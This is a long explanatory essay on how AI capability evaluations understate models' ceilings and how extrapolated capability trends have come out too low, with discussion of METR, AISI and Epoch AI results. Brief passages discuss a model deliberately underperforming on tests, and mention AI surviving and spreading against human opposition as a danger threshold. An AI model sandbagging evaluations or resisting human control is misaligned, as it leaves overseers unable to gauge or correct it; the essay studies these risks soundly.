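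The starting token limit also explains why AISI's account of the same kind of experiment sounds more dramatic. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25 percent. Many evaluators already allow more than 1 million tokens on those benchmarks, so their tests would miss less of a model's capability.

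The evidence is strongest for cybersecurity. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that models solved about 8 percent of its tasks only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the limit raised scores by roughly the same number of points. A run at the 50-million limit cost about 10 dollars on average and never more than 60, so an ordinary user could easily afford one.

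Low token limits distort time-horizon estimates the most. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to how long the task takes a skilled person, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated 80 percent horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14. The size of that increase is uncertain because the longest task in AISI's narrow cyber suite takes 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation.

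Evaluators sometimes keep a low token limit on purpose. AISI explains that without its limit of 2.5 million tokens, the best models succeed so often on its cyber tasks that it can't calculate a horizon. The limit keeps an old test usable for longer, but the results understate what the models can do. With better elicitation, the models would have reached the test's ceiling sooner.

More tokens don't always help. METR raised the token limit for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from the usual 8 million to 32 million, and the model's time horizon barely changed. METR's tasks may need fewer tokens than AISI's hardest ones, or Opus 4.5 may have been unable to use the extra tokens well. AISI has cautioned that its cyber results may not apply to all software engineering.

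Differences in compute also complicate comparisons between scaffolds. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) tested several scaffolds on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games. For each model setup, the scaffolds that scored higher also cost more to run. They may have scored higher because they made the model think longer, but an agent that does well also reaches more levels, which adds to the cost.

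### Repeated attempts

Suppose Heron has a 10 percent chance of solving a problem at each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

$$1-0.9^{10}=0.65$$

or 65 percent. But ten attempts produce ten answers, and someone has to pick one. A user who picks at random still has a 10 percent chance of being right.

A checker makes the extra attempts useful, and how useful they are depends largely on how good the checker is. Suppose the checker accepts every right answer but also some wrong ones, and the user takes the first answer it accepts.

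| Share of wrong answers the checker accepts | Chance that the user ends up with a right answer |
|---|---|
| 0% | 65% |
| 10% | 46% |
| 30% | 27% |
| 100% | 10% |

How much repeated attempts raise a score also depends on whether their outcomes are independent. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's repeated attempts at one of METR's tasks usually all had the same outcome. If Heron always solves the same 10 problems out of 100 and never solves the others, its average is also 10 percent, but ten attempts at each problem won't increase the number it solves.

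McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers to each problem. In one version of the experiment, the system reported whether each submission was right, and in the other it only confirmed that the submission had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with the feedback and 9.3 without it. The difference was much smaller on SWE-Bench Pro, where the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points, probably because a model repairing software can run the program to check its answer.

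Even the gains without feedback are higher than a user could expect, because the model got credit if any of its submissions was right. A user would have to choose one without the answer key. When the researchers counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks, but not on SWE-Bench Pro, where models that found a correct answer tended to keep it.

When a test uses a checker, part of the measured performance comes from the checker. As with Fowler and colleagues' perfect chooser, the gain counts only if a user would have a similar checker, such as a program's own test suite.

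### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is the hardest case because it changes the model. If Heron's chemistry score rises from 40 to 70 percent after training on examples, the model may have learned chemistry, or it may already have been able to do the chemistry and learned only what kind of answer the evaluator wanted.

Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, approached this by training only a small random selection of a model's parameters, which limited how much training could change. Training only 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the gap between a model that had only been pre-trained and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands or tens of thousands closed 95 percent of it.

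Language models have billions of parameters. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes, about as much as two or three lines of text. A model cannot learn a subject from that little information, so most of the knowledge behind the improvement must already have been in the model.

These gaps are probably larger than the ones in ordinary tests, because evaluators usually test models that developers have already trained to follow instructions. A model that has only been pre-trained hasn't learned to do this, and some of its improvement from fine-tuning may come only from learning the answer format. The fully fine-tuned score isn't a ceiling either, since better training examples might have raised it further.

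*Bits That Count*, a later paper, measures the same distinction in bits. It uses excess description length, which is the amount of information useful for prediction that a model takes in during training. The theory behind this measure is in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026). Models that already had an ability needed orders of magnitude less information to reach a given performance than models that had to learn it, and sometimes they needed only a single example.

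If Heron's chemistry score jumps to 70 percent after ten examples, fine-tuning has probably revealed an ability the model already had, whereas a slow climb over 50,000 examples probably means that fine-tuning added one. Many real cases will involve some of both. The difference matters in practice because an ability that one example can bring out is available to almost anyone who can fine-tune the model, and an evaluator who leaves out fine-tuning may miss it.

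### Old models and missing settings

Some critics think what most researchers publish is a larger problem than what the best evaluators miss. In *Frontier Lag* (posted in May 2026, revised in September), Gringras and Salahshoor examined 18,574 papers from 2022 to early 2026 that evaluated language models. They used Epoch AI's index to compare the models in each paper with the best public model at the time of the test.

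The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it grew by about 4 points a year. The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18 percent of the papers with full text available said when the researchers ran their tests, and Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the other dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was 3.5 points. Either the estimated dates are often too late, or researchers who report dates also tend to use newer models.

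This is mostly a different shortfall from Heron's. A researcher who tests a two-year-old model with an excellent setup may measure that model correctly and still get a result far below the frontier. The mistake is to treat that result as a fact about AI in general. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5 percent of the abstracts present their conclusions that way.

Weak elicitation can make this worse, but readers often can't tell whether it did. Only 21 percent of the full-text papers on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was on. In an illustrative calculation, Gringras and Salahshoor multiply the effects of old models, missing tools and other handicaps, which leaves just 12 percent of the frontier's capability. The calculation assumes that the handicaps act independently, and several of the comparisons behind it also involve a change of model.

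Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests, so they don't know how many conclusions would change. A paper reporting that a small, old model failed at medical diagnosis might have reached the same conclusion with the best model available.

### Why success proves more than failure

Suppose an evaluator shows Heron two programs that are identical except for one character, which makes the second program crash, and asks whether each one will run. If Heron can't tell the programs apart, it has to give the same answer both times, and one answer will be wrong. If it gets both right, it must have detected the difference.

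If Heron gives the same answer twice, there are two possible explanations. It may have missed the difference, or it may have noticed the difference without using it, perhaps because the prompt was confusing. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, builds a general theory on this asymmetry. He describes a model's reply to an input $s$ as

$$\text{reply}=E(P(s))$$

where $P$ turns the input into what the model perceives and $E$ turns that into a reply. If $P(s)=P(s')$, the replies to $s$ and $s'$ must be the same. But identical replies do not imply that $P(s)=P(s')$, because $E$ can give one reply to two different perceptions. The name "partition theory" comes from the way $P$ divides all possible inputs into groups that the model cannot tell apart.

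Mahran applies the same reasoning to the evaluator. If a grader can't tell a good proof from a brilliant one, a model gets no extra credit for being able to write the brilliant one. Passing therefore shows that a model is at least as discerning as the test requires, but not how much further its ability goes. At that point, more elicitation doesn't help, though a grader that can distinguish better proofs might.

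A model may also underperform on purpose. Mahran concludes that behavioural tests alone can't establish that a model lacks an ability unless we assume it is cooperating.

The theory concerns what a model can distinguish, which is necessary for doing a task but not sufficient. It also ignores luck. In the example above, tossing a coin for each program would get both right a quarter of the time. In practice, a success proves capability only after the evaluator has ruled out lucky guesses, memorised answers and cheating. McFadyen and colleagues, for example, counted a model as capable of a task only if it solved the task in at least two separate runs.

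Failures give some information about a model's limits. If Heron fails a task 30 times in a row, its chance of success with that setup is probably below 10 percent, because a model with a 10 percent chance would fail that many times in a row only about 4 percent of the time. But the chance could easily be 1 percent, in which case someone with a reliable checker and enough money for 500 independent attempts would succeed more than 99 percent of the time. A different scaffold might also raise the chance of success per attempt from 1 percent to 50 percent.

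### Signs that the ceiling is near

If an evaluator keeps improving a setup and the score stops rising, the score may be close to the ceiling. McFadyen and colleagues use a simple rule for token limits. They compare the score at the highest limit with the score at half that limit, and convert the difference into points per tenfold increase:

$$g=\frac{y(\text{limit})-y(\text{limit}/2)}{\log_{10}2}$$

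They count a curve as flattened if $g$ is less than 1. For example, a model that scores 60.0 percent with 5 million tokens and 60.2 percent with 10 million has a $g$ of 0.2/0.301, or about 0.7, so its curve has flattened. None of the six models' curves had flattened at 10 million tokens on Terminal-Bench, while all six had flattened on HealthBench by the usual limit of 16,000 tokens.

If each doubling of the limit adds 3 points, a curve may look nearly flat on a chart with a linear scale, but ten more doublings would add 30 points. At AISI's prices, they would also raise the average cost of a run from 10 dollars to about 10,000. Whether the ceiling includes those 30 points therefore depends on the budget.

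A flat curve also shows only that one kind of effort has stopped helping. On HealthBench, longer runs added almost nothing, but letting models resubmit their answers raised the share of good answers by about 14 points. Other curves flatten because of a time limit or the test itself. On The Last Ones, a long simulated cyberattack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview both levelled off. Sonnet 4.5 had probably reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps, which left it less room to improve.

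Evaluators can also compare different methods. METR's result is reassuring because engineers at different organisations built ReAct and Claude Code separately, and Opus 4.5 did about equally well with both. But a model can get similar totals with two scaffolds while solving different cases. *From Evidence to Action* found no clear difference in overall score between two scaffolds for the same Qwen model, but the model solved 75 of the 570 cases only with Qwen's own scaffold and 59 only with Inspect. Counting a case as solved if either scaffold worked would add 10 to 13 points to the score, though some of that gain would be luck.

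Agreement between methods is more convincing when they have less in common. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common approaches: prompting a model that does not refuse requests, and fine-tuning a model for the specific task. Two scaffolds may share a weakness that fine-tuning lacks. But fine-tuning needs good examples, and Greenblatt and Roger warn that it may be unreliable when a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people who write the demonstrations. Evaluators would also have the most trouble finding such abilities any other way.

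Reading a model's failed attempts can also help show how far its score is below its ceiling. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 transcripts and found refusals and faulty tools among the problems. METR found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers for extra spaces or line breaks. If many of a model's failures have causes like these, its score is below its ceiling even if the curve is flat. If nearly all of them come from wrong ideas that the model had ample time to correct, the gap is probably smaller.

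All these checks depend on the methods people know at the time. Hofstätter and colleagues point out that researchers have sometimes drawn new abilities out of a model long after its release.

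## Do extrapolated capability trends come out too low?

Since 2024, forecasts that extend past trends in AI capability have been too low more often than too high. Progress sped up, and a trend fitted to several years includes the earlier, slower ones. A constant elicitation gap would not cause this error, because it doesn't change the trend's slope.

### Past forecasts and what followed

In March 2025, METR reported that the best models' time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model at the time had a 50 percent horizon of about 50 minutes. METR also noted that horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, but the early-2026 forum post *METR Time Horizons* points out that METR had only six data points for the faster rate.

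The table starts from 50 minutes in March 2025 and applies the long-run doubling time and a faster one of four months.

| | February 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast, doubling every 7 months | 2.5 hours | 6 hours |
| Forecast, doubling every 4 months | 5.6 hours | 27 hours |
| Reported | about 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) | about 40 hours (GPT-6 Astra) |

The February forecast that assumes a seven-month doubling time is below METR's entire interval for Opus 4.6, which runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The forecast that assumes a four-month doubling time is just inside it. Going from 50 minutes to 40 hours in 20 months means doubling about every 3.6 months, although the 40-hour figure comes from a press report and METR had changed its tasks by then.

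A single noisy measurement can also create a false change in the trend. An increase from 12 hours in February to 40 in November is a doubling every 5.2 months, which looks like a slowdown. But when METR left out its public tasks, its estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 7 hours, and starting from 7 hours makes the doubling time 3.6 months again.

Estimates of the doubling time fell as more models came out. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) put it at 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. With METR's enlarged task set of January 2026, it was about four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and three months for 2025 models alone. Newsroom America gives four months for the chart that METR updated in November 2026, and reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Errors in the human task times probably don't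 explain the change, since ErnestScribbler found that allowing for them barely affects the doubling time.

On 14 January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra forecast how long it would be by the end of the year. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours, but she raised her median to 24 hours because recent progress looked faster. She gave a 20 percent chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20 percent chance of more than about 40. The next month, METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6.

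The results behind that estimate convinced Cotra that she had forecast too low. The test had 19 software tasks that should take a person more than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she raised her guess for the end of 2026 to more than 100 hours. If the 40-hour report is right, her January median was too low, but her revised guess may be too high. METR might not be able to measure a 100-hour horizon even if a model had one.

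The forecast in the Rosetta Stone paper, from late 2025, is harder to check because it runs to October 2028. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models were gaining 0.55 units of capability a year, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 0.67. They extended this rate to predict a score of about 4.4 in October 2028, compared with GPT-5's 2.65. They called the forecast naive because it ignores what drives progress and whether that could change. They converted 0.55 units a year to a time horizon that doubles every four or five months.

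On the current Epoch index, 0.55 units is about 13 points, so the forecast implies a score of about 159 for the best model in April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, released that month, scored about 161 by outside estimates, though Todd had heard that this was slightly too high (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). So the forecast was roughly right for its first half-year.

More recent evidence suggests that the forecast is falling behind. In November 2026, METR estimated that capability across all developers had grown 1.4 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If the earlier pace was 13 points a year, the newer pace is about 18, and the forecast falls another 5 points behind each year. This comparison is rough because METR used Anthropic's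 version of the index.

Expectations of fast progress have also been too high. Before GPT-5 came out, Greenblatt thought there were reasonably compelling arguments that 2025 would bring very fast progress, perhaps an 8-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. In Greenblatt's scenario, companies would get large jumps from much more reinforcement learning and bigger training runs, but progress in 2025 was only somewhat faster than before.

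### Why a trend fitted across a break lags

Suppose a capability index starts at 100, gains 8 points a year for two years, and then gains 15 in the third year, reaching 131. The average gain is 10.3 points a year, so an analyst who extends the average forecasts 141.3 for the fourth year. If the index gains 15 points again, it reaches 146, and the forecast is 4.7 points too low.

A straight line fitted to the four values by ordinary regression does worse. It rises by 10.1 points a year but is already about 2 points below the latest value. It gives 139 for the fourth year, 7 points too low.

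The error shrinks slowly as new data arrive. If the index keeps gaining 15 points a year and the analyst updates the average every year, the next three forecasts are too low by 3.5, 2.8 and 2.3 points. The first error is bigger if the slow period is longer. With eight slow years before the break instead of two, the first forecast would be 6.2 points too low.

The same arithmetic gives forecasts that are too high after a slowdown. If the index gains 15 points a year for two years and then 8, the average is 12.7, and the next forecast is 4.7 points too high if the slower pace holds.

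Using only the latest year would remove the lag, but then one unusual year could mislead the analyst. After gains of 8, 8 and 15, it matters what the 15 was:

| What happens next | Next gain | Error if the forecast gain is 10.3 | Error if the forecast gain is 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The faster pace holds | 15 | 4.7 too low | none |
| The third year was a one-off jump | 8 | 2.3 too high | 7 too high |
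| Progress keeps speeding up | 22 | 11.7 too low | 7 too low |

All three cases look identical at the end of the third year.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compares eight curves on four measures of capability. The first two are the Epoch index and the logarithm of METR's 50 percent time horizon. The third is a mathematics index that Epoch AI built with an item response model from results on individual questions, and the fourth is a similar index for WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code.

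| Curve | Formula | What it assumes about progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $a+bt$ | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Two separate straight lines | Reasoning models have their own level and pace |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two joined at a break | The pace changes at most once |
| Log-augmented | $a+t(b+c\ln t)$ | The pace rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | $a+bt+ct^2$ | The pace rises by the same amount each year |
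| Power law | $a+b(t+t_0)^p$ | The pace rises, by an amount that depends on $p$ |
| Exponential | $a+be^{ct}$ | The pace rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | $a+b/(t_0-t)$ | Capability becomes infinite at date $t_0$ |

A flexible curve nearly always fits past data better than a straight line, so Epoch AI judged the curves on data that had not been used to fit them. For the Epoch index, it fitted each curve to AI models released up to June 2024 and measured the curve's error on later models. It then repeated this, adding one more model to the fitting data each time. Its main criterion was the error over the six months after each cut-off.

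Epoch AI also tried several ways of choosing the data, because companies had begun to release models more often. A burst of small releases can look like faster progress if every new record gets equal weight. Some versions of the analysis therefore used only the main numbered releases, and others used the best available performance on each day. The broad conclusions stayed the same.

Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had sped up on every measure except WeirdML. Fitting separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem before answering, started above the earlier trend and then improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did about as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate. Those curves can give similar forecasts over six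 months but very different ones over three years.

The test shows that separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models describe the period well, and that they would have helped a forecaster once a few reasoning models existed. It does not show that anyone could have forecast the break. Epoch AI chose this curve in 2026, when reasoning models were already well known. An analyst in June 2024 had none to fit a line to, because companies released the first ones later that year.

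The cause of the change is also unclear. Within a few months, companies had started using more reinforcement learning, letting models do more computation for each answer, and training them to write out their reasoning. Epoch AI cannot separate these effects, and each could run out at a different time.

WeirdML scores showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, conditions that companies have not focused on in recent training. If newer models benefit more from tools and extra attempts than older ones did, WeirdML scores will understate their progress. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so its test might have missed a real acceleration in the scores.

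### Models the public has not seen

The public record also lags the frontier, because companies use their best models internally before releasing them. METR warns that its published horizons are not a complete record of the most capable models. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and METR does not evaluate every model. For instance, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 still had no published horizon after METR's update in May 2026.

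A constant release delay lowers the public record of capability but doesn't change its slope. If capability rises by 15 points a year and companies release each model four months after they could first use it, the public record is 5 points too low but still rises by 15 points a year. If the delay grows from two months to six over a year, the public record rises by only 10 points that year, which would look like a slowdown to an analyst even though capability still rose by 15.

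Outside evaluators have begun to see some of what is missing. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a study of AI risk. METR then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Its staff interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal results for released and unreleased models. However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the staff did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models themselves.

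METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny reports that growth on Anthropic's version of the index since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

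METR suggested two explanations for why the figure drops to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, or Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the acceleration would come from better measurement.

Readers can check little of this themselves because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the matter.

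The delay matters for safety because a model can be influential inside a company before outsiders see it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

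The assessment surprised even forecasters who expected fast progress. Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and others had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. In August 2026, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, still gave only a 50 percent chance that AI would match the best human AI researchers before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that, after METR's report, all of them expected this to happen in 2027. That is a large revision to base on an estimate as uncertain as METR's.

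### Will the faster pace last?

*METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. Reinforcement learning began as a small part of the cost of training, so companies could increase it very quickly. Once it takes up a sizable share of their computing, they can expand it only as fast as their total computing grows. Time horizons would then go back to doubling about every seven months, but after two years of doubling every 3.5 months, they would be about ten times as long as the old trend implied. The acceleration would be a large one-off jump, and forecasts that extended the latest pace would be too high.

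In spring 2026, Todd considered similar explanations for Mythos Preview's score on Anthropic's index, which represented about six months of progress in two months. He thought it was most likely a fluke or the result of an unusually large increase in training compute, which Anthropic could not keep repeating. He doubted that AI was already speeding up research enough to explain it. Anthropic's researchers had said Mythos made them about four times as productive, but Todd preferred an outside estimate of 1.6 times. Because research also needs compute for experiments, he estimated that a 1.6-fold productivity gain would speed up overall progress by only about 1.2 times.

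METR's assessment has weakened the case for Todd's view. By November the faster pace had lasted about a year, which makes a fluke less likely, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but stressed that this was a guess and thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

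How long the speed-up lasts depends partly on how much of it comes from AI's own work. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) distinguishes AI's contribution to research from the possibility that research simply became easier, for example because reinforcement learning worked so well. AI's contribution can grow as the models improve, in which case forecasts that assume a constant pace would keep coming out too low. If research just became easier, the speed-up could end when that easy period does. Davidson thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still become a bottleneck even with AI doing much of the work.

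Fitting a curve that levels off would not show when progress will slow. METR explains that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different plateaus. Data from a period of rapid growth therefore contain almost no information about the final limit.

### Does the acceleration depend on what is tested?

Epoch AI found acceleration on measures made up largely of programming and mathematics problems, the kind best suited to reinforcement learning. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers a program cannot check. METR's latest results on tasks that need judgement are weak, which fits this warning, but results from one date cannot show how fast a skill is improving.

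*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's figures for AI on their own research work with METR-style time horizons that Naam estimated from index scores. At 80 percent reliability, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolated.

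The difference in level is not surprising, because real research is messier than a self-contained test, and METR does not claim that its horizons apply to real research. The slower growth is better evidence against using benchmark trends to forecast real work, although it covers only a few months at one company. An extrapolation can be too low for the benchmark and still too high for the work people want to forecast.

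The trend may also steepen because ability is measured by task length. Cotra points out that a month-long software project often consists of shorter jobs that several people could share. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, a group of them might complete much longer projects by dividing the work, and measured horizons could rise sharply after a modest improvement in ability. One reader of Todd's essay objected that junior programmers who can finish a task of several weeks still can't lead a project that lasts years, which may mean that planning a long project is a separate skill.

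Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the more basic objection that AI capability has no scale of equal steps for judging whether progress is speeding up. But the choice of scale cannot explain why METR's seven-month trend was too low, because the forecast and the result were both measured in hours.

### Extrapolation as a safety margin

For someone who wants to rule out a danger, a forecast that is too low is the more serious mistake. METR therefore used a deliberately aggressive forecast in November 2025, when it assessed OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The model's 50 percent horizon was 2 hours and 42 minutes. METR wanted to know how capable OpenAI's models could become over the next six months, including models that the company had not released:

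1. It repeatedly drew random samples from its data. Each sample gave a different estimate of the model's current horizon and of how fast OpenAI's horizons had been growing.
2. It extended each sample's trend from a date before the model's release, because OpenAI might already have had an equally capable model in internal use.
3. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the forecasts, a value that only 1 in 40 exceeded.

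If horizons double every four months, moving the starting date two months earlier raises every forecast by about 40 percent.

For April 2026 this gave a worst-case horizon of 13 hours and 25 minutes. METR thought that most other ways of extending the same trend would give less than 20 hours. It judged that even an AI with a 20-hour horizon probably couldn't speed up AI research tenfold, or survive and spread on its own against human opposition, partly because agents usually did worse in messy real situations than on METR's tests.

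The percentile covers uncertainty about the past trend, but not the chance that the trend will break. METR said an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing could invalidate the forecast. OpenAI also assured METR that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically and had not artificially suppressed the model's abilities. METR relied on these assurances without verifying them. If they were wrong, the forecast would have started too low.

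At the usual pace of doubling every four months, the model's time horizon would have grown from 2 hours and 42 minutes to about 6.4 hours by April. The worst case was about twice that, which left a margin of roughly four months of progress. If the pace had doubled on the day of the assessment, the horizon would have reached about 15 hours by April, above the worst case but still below 20 hours.

METR's bound held comfortably for the OpenAI models it measured next. By February 2026, METR had put GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex at about 6.5 hours each. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was at about 12 hours that month, and in May METR put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. These last two results do not refute METR's forecast, which covered only OpenAI, but the forecast would have been too low within six months if applied to the whole industry.

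METR also had to consider whether its test could measure a horizon that long. It calculated the horizon of an imaginary agent that matched the best result by any real agent on each task. This was about 10 hours, or 15 and a half hours without seven tasks that seemed faulty. A real agent could not have matched this score, because it included lucky successes, but it suggested that the test could measure horizons above 2 hours and 42 minutes. The worst-case forecast was already close to the imaginary agent's horizon.

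Once models are reported to finish tasks that take a person 40 hours, an evaluator can no longer rely on a bound of 20 hours to show that they aren't dangerous, and needs other evidence. The models aren't necessarily dangerous, since METR never said that danger begins at 20 hours. By March 2026, Cotra similarly no longer saw a solid trend that could rule out full automation of AI research that year, though she still thought it unlikely, at about 10 percent.

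## Does the output-gap bias carry over to AI capability?

A trend in AI scores can mislead a forecaster even if progress keeps a steady pace, when the gap between the best scores and what the models could have achieved widens or narrows. In economics, Coibion and colleagues found that estimates of potential output sink towards actual output in a long slump. That bias mostly doesn't carry over to AI, because the best score on record can't fall. A one-sided error, more like the one in Friedman's plucking model, does carry over. Both conclusions are inferences, since the economists tested only economic data.

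### How a changing shortfall bends the trend

The observed level is the true level minus the shortfall, or $y=y^*-s$. The change from one year to the next is therefore

$$\Delta y=\Delta y^*-\Delta s$$

Suppose the AI frontier starts at 100 on a scale with no maximum and rises by 10 points a year. An evaluator records the best scores for three years and extends the trend for three more. At the end of those six years, the frontier is at 160.

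| Shortfall during the three years | Score at the start | Score after 3 years | Measured growth per year | Forecast for year 6 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 6 | 94 | 124 | 10 | 154 | 6 too low |
| Shrinks from 8 to 2 | 92 | 128 | 12 | 164 | 4 too high |
| Grows from 2 to 8 | 98 | 122 | 8 | 146 | 14 too low |

In general, a forecast $h$ years ahead misses the frontier by $-(s+h\,\Delta s)$, where $s$ is the shortfall when the measurements end. With the shrinking shortfall, the forecast is exactly right after one year and too high after that. Extending that trend to year 6 assumes a shortfall of −4, which would require the models to do more than they can. The shortfall therefore has to stop shrinking at some point. Once it reaches zero, measured growth drops from 12 points a year to 10, and people may think that AI progress has slowed.

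The growing shortfall causes a larger error that is also harder to notice, because the evaluator's score forecasts remain accurate. If the shortfall keeps growing at the same rate, it reaches 14 points in year 6. The best score that year is 146, as the evaluator forecast, but the evaluator's estimate of the frontier is 14 points too low.

### Is the shortfall growing or shrinking?

METR's time horizons may be closest to the case with a constant shortfall. ErnestScribbler found that an error shared across the human task times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 without changing the doubling time much. If horizons double every four months, an error that large would shift when models reach any given horizon by about five months. But if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger testers, its estimates are too low by more for the best models than for older ones, which makes the trend too shallow.

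Other evidence suggests a growing shortfall. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum post from spring 2026, attributes much of the real-world improvement between April and December 2025 to Claude Code and Codex rather than to better models. METR doesn't use those tools in its regular measurements, so its scores might have fallen further behind real-world performance. METR's own comparison found no gain from either tool, but the agents worked alone in that test. The post could still be right about everyday programming, where a person can answer the agent's questions.

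Unreleased models may also be adding to the shortfall. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no other change of pace. A single jump no longer fits once internal models are included, and the estimated speed-up rises from about 1.7 to 1.9 times.

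The shortfall can also grow when progress speeds up, even if nobody gets worse at elicitation. *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, a LessWrong discussion from the time of GPT-5, includes a guess that spending vastly more computing on each task would show what models will otherwise do 6 to 12 months later, though at an impractical cost. With a fixed delay of 6 months, the gap is 5 points if the frontier gains 10 points a year, and 10 points if it gains 20.

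The choice of scaffold seems to matter less for newer models on software repair than it did in 2024, so the shortfall on those tasks has probably shrunk.

Evaluators could settle some of this by retesting old models, since a trained model stays the same. Economists have no equivalent, because they can't rerun 2009 with stronger demand. Suppose Heron scored 52 percent on release and scores 71 percent with the best setup available two years later, while a newer model scored 80 percent on release and scores 86 percent with the same later setup. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, the shortfall at release was about 0.4 units of capability for Heron and 0.2 for the newer model. The later setup may suit the newer model better, which would hide part of Heron's shortfall, and companies don't keep old models available forever. Retesting is still the most direct way to find out whether $\Delta s$ is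 positive or negative.

### A record cannot slump

Potential output estimates follow GDP down in a slump because they work much like a moving average. A record of best scores is a running maximum, so lower scores don't pull it down. If the best score is 50 and the next ten models score 40, the record is still 50.

A second difference is that GDP can be above or below potential output, while a model can't truly perform above its capability ceiling. Once an evaluator has corrected a score for luck, memorised answers and cheating, any remaining error therefore means the score understates the ceiling. An economist needs more data to know whether GDP is above or below potential.

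The plucking model has the same one-sided structure, and it suggests roughly how large the resulting bias might be in economics. In *A Plucking Model of Business Cycles* (Dupraz, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2019), unemployment averages 5.8 percent but would be 4.6 percent without shocks. If output is about 2 percent lower for each extra point of unemployment, a trend through average output would be roughly 2.4 percent below the level the economy would reach without shocks. Averaging the scores of many AI models or setups also underestimates the capability ceiling, often by much more.

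The comparison with Friedman's string also has a limit. In his analogy, output springs back toward its ceiling after each downturn, so economists can look for the ceiling in good years. CBO did something similar when it checked its estimates against 1987, 1997 and 2005. An AI model's score rises only if someone finds a better setup, so there is no particular date when it must have been close to its ceiling.

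### Inflation as an outside signal

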